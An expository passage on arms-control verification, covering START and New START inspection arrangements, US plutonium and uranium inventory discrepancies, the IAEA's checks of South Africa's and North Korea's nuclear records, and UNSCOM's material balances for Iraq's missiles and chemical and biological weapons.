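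An early count date gives a state less time for such moves. The INF data were as of 1 November 1987, about five weeks before the signing, and the START data were as of 1 September 1990, eleven months before. But a government knows during the talks what the treaty is likely to cover, and usually has years to prepare.

### The argument over New START's lighter checks

START expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, took effect on 5 February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. For the 14 months in between, neither side could inspect the other's long-range forces. The 2002 Moscow Treaty was still in force, but it had no inspections of its own and did not define the warheads it limited, so each government announced its own count.

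New START kept the data exchange, the notifications and the serial numbers, and it cut back most of the rest.

| | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Count of new mobile missiles | Permanent monitors at the plant gate | 48 hours' notice before a missile leaves the plant |
| Short-notice inspections a year | 28 | 18 |
| Sites open to American inspectors | About 70 | 35 |
| Time to prepare once inspectors name a site | 9 hours | 24 hours |
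| Serial numbers | Mobile missiles only | All long-range missiles and heavy bombers |
| Warheads on a missile | A standard number for each type | The number actually on each missile |
| Destruction of mobile missiles | Inspectors watch the final stages | Inspectors see the debris of at least half |

A working group convened by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, opposed the New START treaty in *New START* (2010). Its main complaint was the loss of the count at Votkinsk, which had given the United States an exact number of new mobile missiles. It pointed out that a country that was cheating would not send accurate notices about what it was hiding, and concluded that "data exchanges do not verify anything." It also feared that Russia could show inspectors the same debris twice.

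The group's best evidence was Russia's record under START. A 2005 State Department report found that Russia had failed to declare some mobile launchers when they first left their factory, and had moved them to an undeclared area more than 60 miles away. The group thought New START would probably miss such a violation because the gate monitors were gone. But START's permanent monitors were stationed outside plants that assembled missiles, not launchers, so the United States evidently found the launchers some other way. Satellites remained available under the new treaty.

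The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that favours arms control, defended the treaty in *Verification of New START* (2010). It argued that the fall from 28 inspections under START to 18 was misleading. Ten of the 18 combined two tasks that START had split between separate visits, checking the list and counting the warheads on a missile, so the new total was equivalent to 28. American inspectors also had 35 sites to cover instead of 70, so there were more visits per site even if each combined visit counts only once. The treaty needed no new baseline inspections because the United States already had 15 years of data on the same sites.

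The Union also showed that START's figures could be badly misleading. START counted each missile as carrying the standard number of warheads for its type, regardless of how many it actually carried. In July 2009 the United States reported more than 5,900 deployed warheads to Russia, while the Pentagon said the true figure was below 2,200. The declaration followed the treaty's rules, but its total was at least two and a half times the Pentagon's figure. New START replaced the standard number with a figure for each missile that inspectors could check.

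The two groups were largely answering different questions. The Union was right about declared sites, where New START gave inspectors better information than START had. Its case was weaker on missiles that Russia might build and never declare, because the 48-hour notice from Votkinsk helped American satellites only when Russia chose to send it. The Congressional Research Service also records the objection that Russia supplied the list of serial numbers, and the United States could not be sure that each number belonged to only one missile.

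How much the loss of the monitors mattered depends on how many missiles Russia could have hidden. The Congressional Research Service put Russian production at six or seven mobile and other long-range missiles a year, compared with dozens a year in the 1980s. If Russia had concealed half of its output for ten years, it would have gained about 30 missiles, or 4 percent of the 700 that the treaty allowed. Heritage would reply that each missile could carry several warheads. It quoted a Russian claim of up to ten on the newest mobile type, so 30 of those could add 300 warheads, almost a fifth of the limit. This worst case requires satellites to miss every second missile leaving a known plant for a decade. Losing the monitors weakened the treaty, but 15 years of counting under START had left much less uncertainty.

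New START's checks worked in its first year. In eleven months the two sides exchanged more than 1,700 notifications, and the United States carried out 16 inspections and Russia 17.

### The end of the exchanges

The INF Treaty expired on 2 August 2019. Under New START, the United States and Russia stopped inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them, so neither could check the other's lists on site for the rest of the treaty's term. Russia suspended its participation after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the treaty has since expired.

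These treaties no longer require either government to give the other lists or notifications, or to allow visits. New START's ban on interfering with the other side's satellites, or concealing missiles from them, ended with the treaty. The two countries are back to estimating each other's production from outside, as they did before 1987, although they start with far better records. Each still has the serial numbers, site diagrams and inspection reports it collected, which will stay useful as long as the same weapons remain in service, but they don't cover missiles built since the last exchange. At the 2011 production rate, a list not updated for five years would be missing more than 30 new Russian missiles.

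## How closely can records of plutonium and uranium production be checked?

Inspectors cannot count plutonium as they count missiles, because plants handle it as a liquid, a powder and a metal. Some of it sticks to the inside of pipes, some goes out with the waste, and a little decays into other elements every year. Every figure in a plutonium account is therefore a measurement or a calculation, with some error. An account is useful for arms control only if its errors are smaller than the amount a state might want to hide. For plutonium that amount is small, since the IAEA treats about 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb.

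### The American plutonium account

No treaty required the United States to publish its past production. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary promised to release the figures in 1994 as part of a drive for openness, and in 1996 the Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons plants, published *Plutonium: The First 50 Years*. According to the report, the government made or acquired 111.4 tonnes of plutonium between 1944 and September 1994, removed 12.0 tonnes and had 99.5 tonnes left.

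The 12 tonnes counted as removed in the Department of Energy's *Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of the same report, include 2.8 tonnes of inventory difference accumulated over 50 years, so "removed" is a loose term for part of the total. The table shows the account as it stood in 1994 and in 2009, using the Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944* (2012).

| Tonnes of plutonium | 1944 to 1994 | 1944 to 2009 |
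|---|---|---|
| Government production | 103.4 | 103.4 |
| Research reactors, foreign countries and US industry | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| Used in nuclear tests and war | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Discarded as waste | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| Consumed or converted in reactors | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Radioactive decay and small write-offs | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Sent to foreign countries and US industry | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Secret transactions and rounding | +0.1 | +0.1 |
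| Inventory difference | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Stock at the end | 99.5 | 95.4 |

An inventory difference of 2.8 tonnes is 350 times the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. The records are therefore too inexact to prove that no plutonium disappeared, though the difference doesn't mean that 2.8 tonnes did. The Department reported in 1996 that no one had ever been caught stealing or diverting any. To detect a loss of 8 kilograms in 111.4 tonnes, an auditor would need totals accurate to about one part in 14,000, and the inventory difference was about one part in 40.

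Most of the Department's explanations concern measurement. Plutonium clings to ducts and processing equipment, where staff cannot weigh it. Plutonium in waste is hard to measure because small amounts are spread through drums of rags or tanks of sludge. Instruments give slightly different readings each time, clerks round figures and copy them wrongly, and spills go unmeasured. Even the main production figure of 103.4 tonnes depends partly on calculation, because plant staff had to estimate the plutonium in reactor fuel before the fuel was dissolved. A 1 percent error in that figure would be about a tonne, enough for about 130 bombs.

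Some of these errors cancel out over the years and others build up. Suppose a plant handles 10 tonnes a year, and its scales are wrong by 10 kilograms each year, sometimes high and sometimes low. After 30 years, the combined error is likely to be about 55 kilograms, because many of the yearly errors offset each other. If the scales always read 10 kilograms low, the error is 300 kilograms. Waste tends to cause errors that build up, because a plant that keeps understating its discards adds to the inventory difference every year.

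The timing supports the Department's view, because about 68 percent of the 2.8 tonnes arose before the late 1960s, when instruments and reactor calculations were cruder. The remaining 0.9 tonnes or so, enough for more than 100 bombs, arose later. The Department also argued that the plants with the greatest throughput had the largest differences, which suggests measurement error. This argument is weaker, because a thief would also have done best at a plant that handled a lot of plutonium and measured it poorly.

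### Plutonium in the pipes and the waste drums

The best evidence that the gap came from bad measurement appeared when the Department closed its plants. Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made weapon parts, finished its clean-up in 2005. Workers emptying the buildings recovered about 0.3 tonnes of plutonium that the books had listed as part of the inventory difference. Workers at Hanford, in Washington State, recovered another 0.1 tonnes. Together, these recoveries reduced the inventory difference from 2.8 to 2.4 tonnes.

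A second correction came from old records of the waste drums that Rocky Flats sent to Idaho for burial between 1954 and 1970. Its staff had recorded 332.5 kilograms of plutonium in them. A joint study by the two sites in 1995 raised the figure to 1,101.2 kilograms, largely because the instruments of the 1950s and 1960s could not measure a drum's contents well. For 1960 alone, the estimate rose from 4.4 to 70.3 kilograms.

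The extra 769 kilograms would account for most of the 0.9 tonnes still unaccounted for at Rocky Flats, but the Department had not yet made that adjustment in its 2012 balance. Making it would reduce the national inventory difference to about 1.6 tonnes, enough for 200 bombs. The reasoning could be circular, since anyone with 0.9 tonnes to explain has a motive to find it in buried drums that nobody will reopen. However, the study also lowered the estimates for 1967 and 1968, which would have made no sense if its only purpose were to explain the missing plutonium. The amount of plutonium in the waste remains far less certain than the amount workers scraped out of the buildings, and the Department itself warns of a wide margin of uncertainty in its waste figures.

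*Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex*, an analysis by the Institute for Policy Studies, an American think tank, argues that if plants threw away more plutonium than they recorded, they may also have made more than they recorded. The Institute puts the extra production at between 0.4 and 3 tons. The Department instead left its production figure unchanged and expects the additional waste to shrink the inventory difference. The Institute's upper estimate looks too high given the Department's later figures. Plutonium in waste rose by 5.8 tonnes between the two reports, but 4.4 tonnes of that had already been recorded as stock and was reclassified as waste. Only about 1.4 tonnes came from new estimates, and the Rocky Flats drums could explain more than half of that. Some undercounting of production is still possible, as the Department concedes that it is uncertain how much plutonium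 its plants made, processed and discarded, especially before 1970.

The surviving records limit how much more closely anyone can check past production. The weapons complex generated hundreds of thousands of accounting entries a year, and many survive only as summaries, particularly those from before 1969, when the government first put the accounts on a computer. Where only summaries survive, an auditor can check them against each other but can no longer trace a given kilogram of material through the plant.

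Even the audits contain mistakes. In 1996 the Department reported that 0.7 tonnes had gone to foreign countries and 0.1 tonnes to American industry. Its 2012 table reverses the two figures, apparently because someone swapped two rows. The error doesn't change the total. Readers can spot it only because both accounts are public.

### The American uranium account

The Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium* (2001), which the government released with some passages deleted, covers uranium that is at least 20 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. By September 1996 the United States had acquired 864.4 tonnes of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and had 620.3 tonnes left. The inventory difference, the gap between the amount in the records and the amount measured, was 3.2 tonnes, half of it at government sites and half at private firms.

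This is about 0.4 percent of everything acquired, compared with 2.5 percent for plutonium, but the absolute amount is still large. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015) puts South Africa's entire stock in 1991 at just over 800 kilograms, and the country had built six bombs by then.

The Department of Energy reported that its calculated and actual stocks of uranium-235 matched exactly, at 620.3 tonnes each, but they matched only because its staff had first subtracted the 3.2-tonne inventory difference, an unexplained gap, as a removal. For total uranium, counting all its forms, the calculated stock was 731.1 tonnes and the actual stock was 740.7, which left 9.6 tonnes more than the records could explain. The likely reason is that workers at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee had mixed highly enriched uranium with less enriched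 material, which increased the total, and nobody could find the figures for blending before 1976.

Secrecy leaves a bigger gap for outsiders than measurement error does. Officials deleted the total of all removals, the amount sent abroad and the amount acquired in secret transactions. A reader can calculate from the remaining lines that the deleted transfers and acquisitions come to a net 32 tonnes of uranium-235. Published exports for peaceful purposes account for 18.6 tonnes of that. Outsiders cannot check the other 13.4 tonnes, which is more than four times the inventory difference.

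The Department also had to correct figures it had already published. In 1994 it had put total production of highly enriched uranium at 994 tonnes, which it now raised by 5 percent to 1,045.4 tonnes. It had reported a surplus of 43 kilograms of uranium-235 at the K-25 plant in Tennessee, but that figure covered only 1987, and the cumulative figure was a shortage of 113 kilograms. The government had volunteered this information and had nothing obvious to gain from the mistakes. Inspectors who found a 5 percent error in a rival's declaration would probably suspect a lie, so an agreement needs a way for states to correct honest mistakes.

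VOA News' *US Releases Uranium Inventory Information* (2016) reports a US stock of 585.6 tonnes in 2013. This figure shows how much the country had used or diluted since 1996 but gives no new information about earlier years.

### South Africa opens its plant records

South Africa made highly enriched uranium in secret in the 1970s and 1980s, then gave up its weapons and accepted inspection. In July 1991 it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Its safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect on 16 September. That month the IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of its member states, asked the agency to verify that South Africa's inventory of nuclear material and facilities was complete. South Africa submitted its first inventory list at the end of October.

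The inspectors could weigh the enriched uranium South Africa showed them, but to find out whether there should have been more, they had to work out how much its pilot enrichment plant had produced over some 15 years. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how they did it.

An enrichment plant takes in uranium and splits it into a small stream that is richer in uranium-235 and a much larger stream that is poorer, which engineers call depleted uranium. The plant cannot create or destroy uranium-235, so the amount going in must equal the amount coming out:

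uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses

Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium containing 0.71 percent uranium-235, or 710 kilograms. It produces 250 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, which contains 225 kilograms of uranium-235. The other 485 kilograms should be in the 99.75 tonnes of depleted uranium, at a concentration of 0.486 percent. An error of 0.02 percentage points in measuring that concentration would put the account off by 20 kilograms of uranium-235, nearly a tenth of the amount in the enriched product.

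South Africa had this problem. When the team calculated the balance for the pilot plant, it found an "apparent discrepancy" but did not publish its size or direction. The plant's managers had measured the valuable enriched uranium carefully, but they had no formal programme for checking measurements of the depleted uranium because they thought it was worth very little. Waldo Stumpf of South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, who had chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling of the bombs, explained at a conference in Italy that the depleted uranium filled more than 270 cylinders and contained far more uranium-235 than the enriched product did (Stumpf, 1995). Staff had not mixed the contents of each cylinder evenly or analysed them accurately, so a sample might not represent the whole cylinder.

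The inspectors therefore needed a second method that did not depend on the depleted uranium. They used the plant's daily operating records to estimate how much enriched uranium it could have produced. A plant of this kind can enrich uranium only while its machinery is running, which uses a great deal of electricity. The team compared electricity consumption, the logs of which sections were working, the operating settings, and the registers of uranium going in and out. To hide a production run, managers would have had to falsify all of these records. The team checked randomly chosen records from throughout the plant's life and examined in detail the periods when output had risen or fallen.

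One such period began in August 1979, when the uranium gas reacted with the hydrogen that carried it and stopped the plant. According to Stumpf, the plant restarted in April 1980, but staff did not withdraw highly enriched uranium again until July 1981. A state could hide production by reporting a long stoppage, and inspectors could compare the stated cause with the maintenance and power records. However, the plant had made enough material for the first bomb by the second half of 1979, and the electricity data went back only to 1980.

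The inspectors were lucky to have the other records. South Africa's agreement, like other comprehensive safeguards agreements, required it to keep records for only five years, but many of the plant's papers had survived from as far back as the mid-1970s. South Africa first offered only the pilot plant's operating records. When the team said this was not enough, South Africa also provided the accounting records, electricity figures, import history and the operators' yearly estimates of unaccounted-for material. The team decided not to use those estimates because they were too unreliable.

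South Africa withheld one important source, the shipping documents for its imported uranium, because it wanted to keep its suppliers' names secret. The figures for imported feed therefore came only from South Africa, and inspectors could not check them against the suppliers' own sales records. Laboratory analysis partly made up for this. If operators had fed the plant with uranium that a foreign supplier had already enriched, they could have produced more bomb material from the same amount of electricity. Inspectors analysed samples for signs of this and found none.

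Inspectors also had to track the highly enriched uranium after it left the plant, because it was not used only for bombs. The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that South Africa used almost 170 kilograms to strengthen fuel for its power reactors, sent about 85 kilograms to a research reactor, and lost about 4 kilograms while making the fuel. A diversion could have been disguised as one of these uses or as a loss. The team checked the fuel plants' accounts and found that they agreed with the declared stock.

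### A secret bomb programme behind a clean report

In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had "found no evidence" that South Africa's list of material or facilities was incomplete. South Africa had not told the inspectors that it had built six nuclear bombs.

Acting on information they had received, inspectors asked to visit Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert. They saw a corrugated metal building, which officials said the air force used for storage and as a workshop. The team reported no evidence that anyone had tested a nuclear device there. This was correct, since South Africa had never tested one, but it gave readers little idea of what the site was for. Engineers had dug two shafts there in the 1970s for an underground test, and Stumpf later said that the metal shed stood over one of them.

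President F. W. de Klerk disclosed South Africa's nuclear weapons programme to parliament on 24 March 1993. South Africa had destroyed most of the classified weapons documents by the previous day, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). It had melted down the bombs' uranium cores and returned the last of the material to the Atomic Energy Corporation by 6 September 1991, ten days before its safeguards agreement took effect.

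Stumpf argued that South Africa had no duty to disclose its past weapons programme when it joined the NPT. He said that the treaty applies only from the date a country joins, and that the IAEA's task was to check nuclear material and facilities, not programmes that had already ended. His case is strong on the wording of the agreement, because every kilogram of bomb uranium that South Africa declared was real and under inspection, whatever form it had been in a month earlier. But he also conceded that inspectors have to look into the past to make sure nothing has been carried over. The inspectors were trying to do this without knowing that Armscor, a state arms company, had held much of the uranium for years.

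After the disclosure, the IAEA brought in nuclear weapons experts and started a second check. It compared Armscor's records of dismantling the uranium parts with the Atomic Energy Corporation's records of receiving them, and concluded that all the highly enriched uranium supplied to Armscor had come back. Surviving workshop log books described how engineers had built each weapon, and the identification numbers on the remaining parts matched those in the books.

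Neither organisation had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium the bomb-makers received, because they thought of it as ordinary metal. This gap mattered less than missing records of bomb fuel would have, because natural and depleted uranium cannot by themselves make a bomb of this type. There were also no records of the dismantling of parts from the demonstration device, the first to contain highly enriched uranium, or from the earlier experimental models.

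The IAEA also recommended that South Africa destroy the remaining drawings, photographs and sensitive parts because they could help someone else build a bomb. It asked South Africa to keep its archive for three months in case inspectors had more questions, and then destroy that as well. Records that prove a programme has ended may also help others repeat it, so an agreement may have to specify which documents the state should destroy after inspectors have read them.

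Meanwhile the team returned to the plant's production records. It made four more visits, examined many thousands of documents and received copies of several thousand, along with samples of the originals. It also obtained technical reports on chemical losses specific to this plant's gas mixture and building materials. These explanations substantially reduced the discrepancy. In September 1993 the IAEA wrote that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the uranium-235 balance was consistent with the feed, allowing for the normal uncertainty in such data, and that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

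This wording is stronger than that of the 1992 report, which said that inspectors had found nothing wrong, because it says that two separate calculations agreed with the declaration. Neither report ruled out a hidden quantity smaller than the uncertainty, for which the IAEA did not publish a figure. The IAEA had also not yet explained a similar discrepancy at South Africa's larger plant, which made fuel for power stations. It gave that plant lower priority because it was designed to produce only low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment.

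The whole check took 21 months. Three officials of the IAEA's safeguards department, von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, recalled that it had required South Africa to cooperate extensively in giving access to closed plants and operating archives. Stumpf described South Africa's offer as access "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason", though he complained that international pressure during the check could have derailed the process.

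### How americium dates plutonium

North Korea gave the IAEA a first report at around the same time but cooperated much less. It said it had separated plutonium from reactor fuel in one small campaign, but inspectors' analysis of samples from the site pointed to several campaigns at different times. They did not need North Korea's records to see this, because decay products build up in plutonium at a known rate after it is separated.

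1. In a reactor, uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium-239, the main ingredient of a plutonium bomb. If the fuel stays in the reactor, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs further neutrons and becomes plutonium-240 and then plutonium-241.
2. Plutonium-241 is unstable and turns into another element, americium-241. It has a half-life of 14.35 years, according to the Department of Energy, so half of any amount will have changed after that time.
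3. To obtain plutonium for a bomb, chemists dissolve the used fuel and separate the plutonium from everything else, including the americium. Newly separated plutonium therefore contains almost no americium.
4. From that day, americium builds up again at a known rate. After one year there are about 5 atoms of it for every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241, after two years about 10, and after three years nearly 16.
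5. An inspector who measures this ratio can calculate how long ago someone separated the plutonium.

If R is the ratio of americium-241 atoms to plutonium-241 atoms, the age in years is:

age = (14.35 ÷ ln 2) × ln(1 + R)

An americium-241 to plutonium-241 ratio of 0.10 gives an age of 1.97 years. The formula ignores the much slower decay of the americium. The American accounts record that radioactive decay, mostly of plutonium-241, had removed about 0.4 tonnes of plutonium by 1994.

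The ratio is the same in a speck of plutonium as in a kilogram, so inspectors can work from dust wiped off equipment. If a state says it separated all its plutonium in one campaign two years ago, every sample should have a ratio of about 0.10. Ratios of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.16 in three different places would suggest that the plutonium is one, two and three years old, which would cast doubt on the state's claim of a single campaign.

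Inspectors would first need to rule out innocent explanations. If chemists failed to remove all the americium, the plutonium will look older than it is. If they purified some of it again a year later, that portion will look younger, and a single campaign could seem like two. Mixing can also hide differences in age, because equal parts of one-year-old and three-year-old plutonium would look almost exactly two years old.

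The plutonium-240 content helps separate these possibilities. This content depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, and chemical purification does not change it. The Department of Energy's *DOE Facilities* classes plutonium with less than 7 percent plutonium-240 as weapon grade and plutonium with 7 to 19 percent as fuel grade. If a sample that looks one year old contains 3 percent plutonium-240 and one that looks three years old contains 6 percent, repurification alone cannot explain the difference, because the two samples came from different fuel. Inspectors can also compare plutonium in waste with the plutonium a state has declared. If both came from the same campaign, they should have the same mix of isotopes.

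### North Korea's waste sites and operating records

Dating plutonium cannot show how much of it a state made. Plutonium of three different ages proves that it was separated at three different times, but each separation could have produced 50 grams or 5 kilograms. This is why the waste was so important. Reprocessing always leaves some plutonium in the waste, and inspectors who know how much is there can estimate how much went through the plant.

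The American accounts show how rough that estimate would be. The United States originally recorded waste equal to about 3.3 percent of its plutonium production. If a reprocessing plant lost plutonium at that rate and inspectors found 300 grams in its waste tanks, the plant would have handled about 9 kilograms. Including the extra plutonium in the Rocky Flats drums raises the American loss rate to 4 percent, and the same 300 grams would then imply only 7.4 kilograms. The first estimate is above the IAEA's 8 kilograms and the second is below it. In a real investigation, inspectors could make a better estimate using measurements from the plant itself, but only if they could reach the waste.

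North Korea refused to let IAEA inspectors visit the waste sites they asked to see. The IAEA can demand a special inspection when a state's information is not enough, but it cannot force its way in. Stumpf, speaking from South Africa's experience, thought such demands easily became confrontational, and gave Iraq and North Korea as examples. The refusal left the inspectors with good evidence of several reprocessing campaigns but no reliable way to work out the total amount of plutonium. It did not prove that the sites held incriminating waste.

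Years later, in negotiations with the United States, North Korea handed over a large set of operating records from its reactor and reprocessing plant. Unlike the americium, such records could help inspectors work out the total, because reactor logs normally include the heat produced. A reactor that makes 1 gram of plutonium per megawatt of heat per day, for example, would make 6 kilograms if it ran at 20 megawatts for 300 days. The logs also show when operators shut down the reactor to change the fuel, and the reprocessing records should show when that fuel reached the chemical plant. Inspectors could then compare those dates with the ages of their samples.

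This check is vulnerable because an operator can log a shutdown that never happened. In this example, a false 100-day shutdown would hide 2 kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors in South Africa could test such an entry against electricity use, visit the plant, interview its staff and compare copies with original documents. Analysts who have only the papers can look for contradictions between the logs, but a careful forger could remove them. The analysts would still need samples from the reactor and the waste to test whether the logs were true.

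Even complete and accurate reactor records would cover only plutonium. They would not show whether the same government was enriching uranium at another site, and a bomb can use either material.

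## What happens when a state has destroyed its own records?

Inspectors in Iraq had the opposite problem to those in North Korea. They could dig where the government said it had destroyed its weapons, but the government said it had destroyed most of the paperwork too. Iraq had not volunteered the historical declaration they were checking. It invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and lost the war that followed, and on 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council set the ceasefire terms in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometres. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would supervise their destruction, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Iraq had 15 days to declare the location, amount and type of everything the resolution covered.

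In 1991 Iraq had 15 days to declare its weapons, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, Iraq declared some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles on 18 April and said that it had no biological weapons programme. It was hiding about two-thirds of its working missiles. The short deadline does not explain the incomplete declaration, because most of the weapons were less than ten years old and the government that had made them was still in power. UNSCOM's *Disarmament* (1999), the Commission's last full account of the case, records Iraq's later admission that it had decided in 1991 to limit what it disclosed.

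Iraq then destroyed much of what it had hidden. Iraqi officials later told inspectors that Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons industry, gave the order in early July 1991. They said the purpose was to remove items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process with UNSCOM", according to *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a report by UNMOVIC, the UN body that replaced UNSCOM in 1999. No inspector watched, although Resolution 687 required supervision, and Iraq admitted the destruction only in March 1992. Seeing each missile destroyed would have settled what happened to it, but Iraq blew up its missiles in secret, and inspectors were still looking for the pieces six years later.

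### Seven years of final declarations

In August 1991 the Security Council demanded "full, final and complete disclosure" from Iraq. Over seven years, Iraq submitted three documents under that title on its chemical weapons, along with about 20 sets of clarifications. It submitted three more on its biological weapons after July 1995. Iraq declared the first of these three void within weeks, a panel of international experts recommended rejecting the second, and the third contained almost nothing new.

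Iraq's account of five mobile missile launchers is typical. Until March 1992 it said it had lost several launchers in its war with Iran in the 1980s. It then said it had destroyed them itself in the summer of 1991. In July 1997 UNSCOM told Iraq this was wrong, and a month later Iraq changed the date to October 1991. When inspectors asked why the army had wanted to keep the launchers, the deputy prime minister ordered his experts, in front of UNSCOM's chairman, not to discuss it.

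Some of Iraq's corrections may have been honest, since officials working from memory will get dates wrong. But Iraq usually changed its account after inspectors had shown that the old one was false, so they had little reason to believe that a new version was the last.

### How inspectors checked the figures

UNSCOM drew up a separate material balance for each type of weapon. These were the main results when its inspections ended in December 1998.

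| Iraq's declaration | Declared amount | Main evidence | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported long-range missiles | 819 | The supplier's delivery data; engine remains | 2 |
| Shells, bombs, rockets and warheads for chemical or biological use, as of January 1991 | 127,941 | Counts of surviving items; fragments; some documents | About 17,900 empty and 650 filled |
| Chemical agent in bulk storage, as of January 1991 | 412.5 tonnes | Destruction of 411 tonnes in front of inspectors | 1.5 tonnes of VX, a nerve agent |
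| Parts and tools for home-made missile engines, destroyed in secret | About 108 tonnes | Fragments and lumps of melted metal | No reliable balance |
| Biological agents | No total that the experts accepted | Import records; laboratory tests on fragments | The whole account |

The accounting worked best for missiles. Iraq said it had imported 819 and had used 8 before 1980, 516 in the war with Iran, 69 in tests and 93 in the Gulf War. Inspectors supervised the destruction of 48 more.

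819 − (8 + 516 + 69 + 93 + 48) = 85

Iraq said it had blown up these 85 missiles in secret. Inspectors dug up the remains in 1996 and 1997, and laboratory analysis identified engines from 83 of them. The Commission therefore regarded 817 of the 819 as accounted for. It could trust the starting total because the foreign supplier had provided delivery data, including engine serial numbers, and the Commission had no evidence of a second supplier. The accounting is still uncertain because outside sources confirmed only some of the 516 wartime firings, and Iraq could have hidden ten missiles by overstating the firings by 2 percent. Inspectors also found no trace of seven home-made missiles that Iraq had listed as destroyed.

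Without a foreign seller's records, inspectors had much less evidence. They searched the sites where Iraq said it had buried destroyed engine parts and found far fewer than the documents listed. Iraq said it had dug up most of the missing parts in 1992 and melted them. When the melted metal was not enough to account for them, Iraq said it had thrown the rest into rivers, which inspectors searched in July 1998. Iraq had shown them 91 metal ingots weighing 89 tonnes, but only 24 contained signs of engine parts, and the same foundries had been melting other scrap at the time. UNSCOM gave up counting parts and asked experts whether Iraq could have built engines at all. They thought it could have assembled a limited number by the end of 1990.

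Laboratory tests could more easily show that a declaration was wrong than establish the correct figures. Iraq declared 25 missile warheads filled with biological agents: five with anthrax spores, 16 with botulinum toxin and four with aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds. Inspectors tested the excavated remains and found traces of anthrax on at least seven warheads. In July 1998 Iraq proposed swapping the anthrax and botulinum figures. Amer Rashid, an Iraqi official, said the new botulinum figure came partly from mathematical reasoning and partly from the test results. An account that officials have adjusted to fit the inspectors' evidence cannot serve as a separate check on that evidence, even if the officials are sincerely trying to work out what happened.

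Inspectors conducted hundreds of interviews about the biological programme, and the answers often contradicted Iraq's written disclosures. Iraq chose which names to supply, and it listed fewer than 132 specialists for the entire chemical weapons programme, while UNMOVIC had the names of more than 325 people at the main plant alone.

### The growth media and the chicken farm

The biological programme came to light because Iraq couldn't explain its imports of growth medium, a nutrient mixture used to grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts of it to test samples from patients, but UNSCOM gathered evidence that Iraq had imported far more than its small civilian biotechnology industry could use. In April 1995 the Commission told the Security Council there was a high risk that Iraq had bought the medium to make weapons. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had used growth media to produce anthrax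 spores and botulinum toxin in bulk, but it still denied having put them into weapons.

The Project on Defense Alternatives, an American research group, counts 17,750 kilograms of growth medium among the items destroyed under UN inspection. About 2,160 kilograms more remained unverified. The inspectors had no declared weapons to start from, so they applied the material balance to an input and tried to trace where it had gone. They could do this even if Iraq destroyed its own purchase orders, because copies were held abroad.

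For years, Iraq told inspectors that papers on its various weapons programmes did not exist or could not be found. After Hussein Kamel defected to Jordan in August 1995, Iraq blamed him for the concealment and handed UNSCOM boxes of documents that had been stored on his chicken farm, containing more than a million pages on the programmes. Iraq also admitted that it had filled weapons with biological agents and deployed them. UNSCOM had to revise favourable conclusions it had already reported to the Security Council, because it had based most of them on Iraq's word.

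The papers were less useful for checking quantities. Only about 200 documents concerned biology, and many were reprints from foreign scientific journals. The chemical files included research reports that supported parts of Iraq's declarations, and two production manuals for ingredients. The files also mentioned manuals for making the finished agents, including VX, but inspectors did not find those manuals. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had handed over selected categories of documents and kept others. After that, whenever Iraq said a record no longer existed, inspectors could point to a million pages that had turned up after similar denials.

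### VX and the air force document

Iraq declared that it had made 3.9 tonnes of VX and had dumped the last 1.5 tonnes on the ground in 1991. It provided documents for its 1988 production but no verifiable evidence for 1990. Soil samples from the dump site contained traces of a VX breakdown product and of a chemical used to stabilise VX. VX had evidently been there, but nobody could tell from the soil whether Iraq had dumped 1.5 tonnes or 150 kilograms. The 1.5 tonnes was a tiny fraction of the 3,859 tonnes of chemical agent that Iraq said it had made in total, but it was 38 percent of the declared VX, the nerve agent that worried the inspectors most.

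Iraq said that it had never filled a weapon with VX, but in 1998 laboratories found VX breakdown products on pieces of missile warheads that Iraq had destroyed. Foreign companies could have helped to settle how much VX Iraq was able to make, but UNSCOM did not get the information it had requested from suppliers on several hundred tonnes of essential ingredients.

Iraq's overall figures for chemical agent fitted together well. Iraq said that it had put 3,315 of the 3,859 tonnes into weapons and discarded about 130, which leaves 414 tonnes, almost exactly the 412.5 tonnes it declared in bulk storage. But the Commission warned that many of its balances rested on accepting Iraq's totals, and that it could not fully verify production or use before 1988.

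In July 1998 an inspection team at Iraqi air force headquarters found a document listing the chemical munitions the air force had used in the war with Iran. It listed about 6,000 fewer bombs than Iraq had declared. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector and did not return it when the Security Council demanded it.

If Iraq had made as many bombs as it declared but dropped 6,000 fewer than it declared, 6,000 more should have been left in 1991. Iraq might instead have made fewer bombs than it declared, or the document might not have covered every unit. To determine which explanation was right, the inspectors needed both the document and the production records behind Iraq's total. By seizing the document, Iraq made the first explanation, which was the most damaging, look the most likely.

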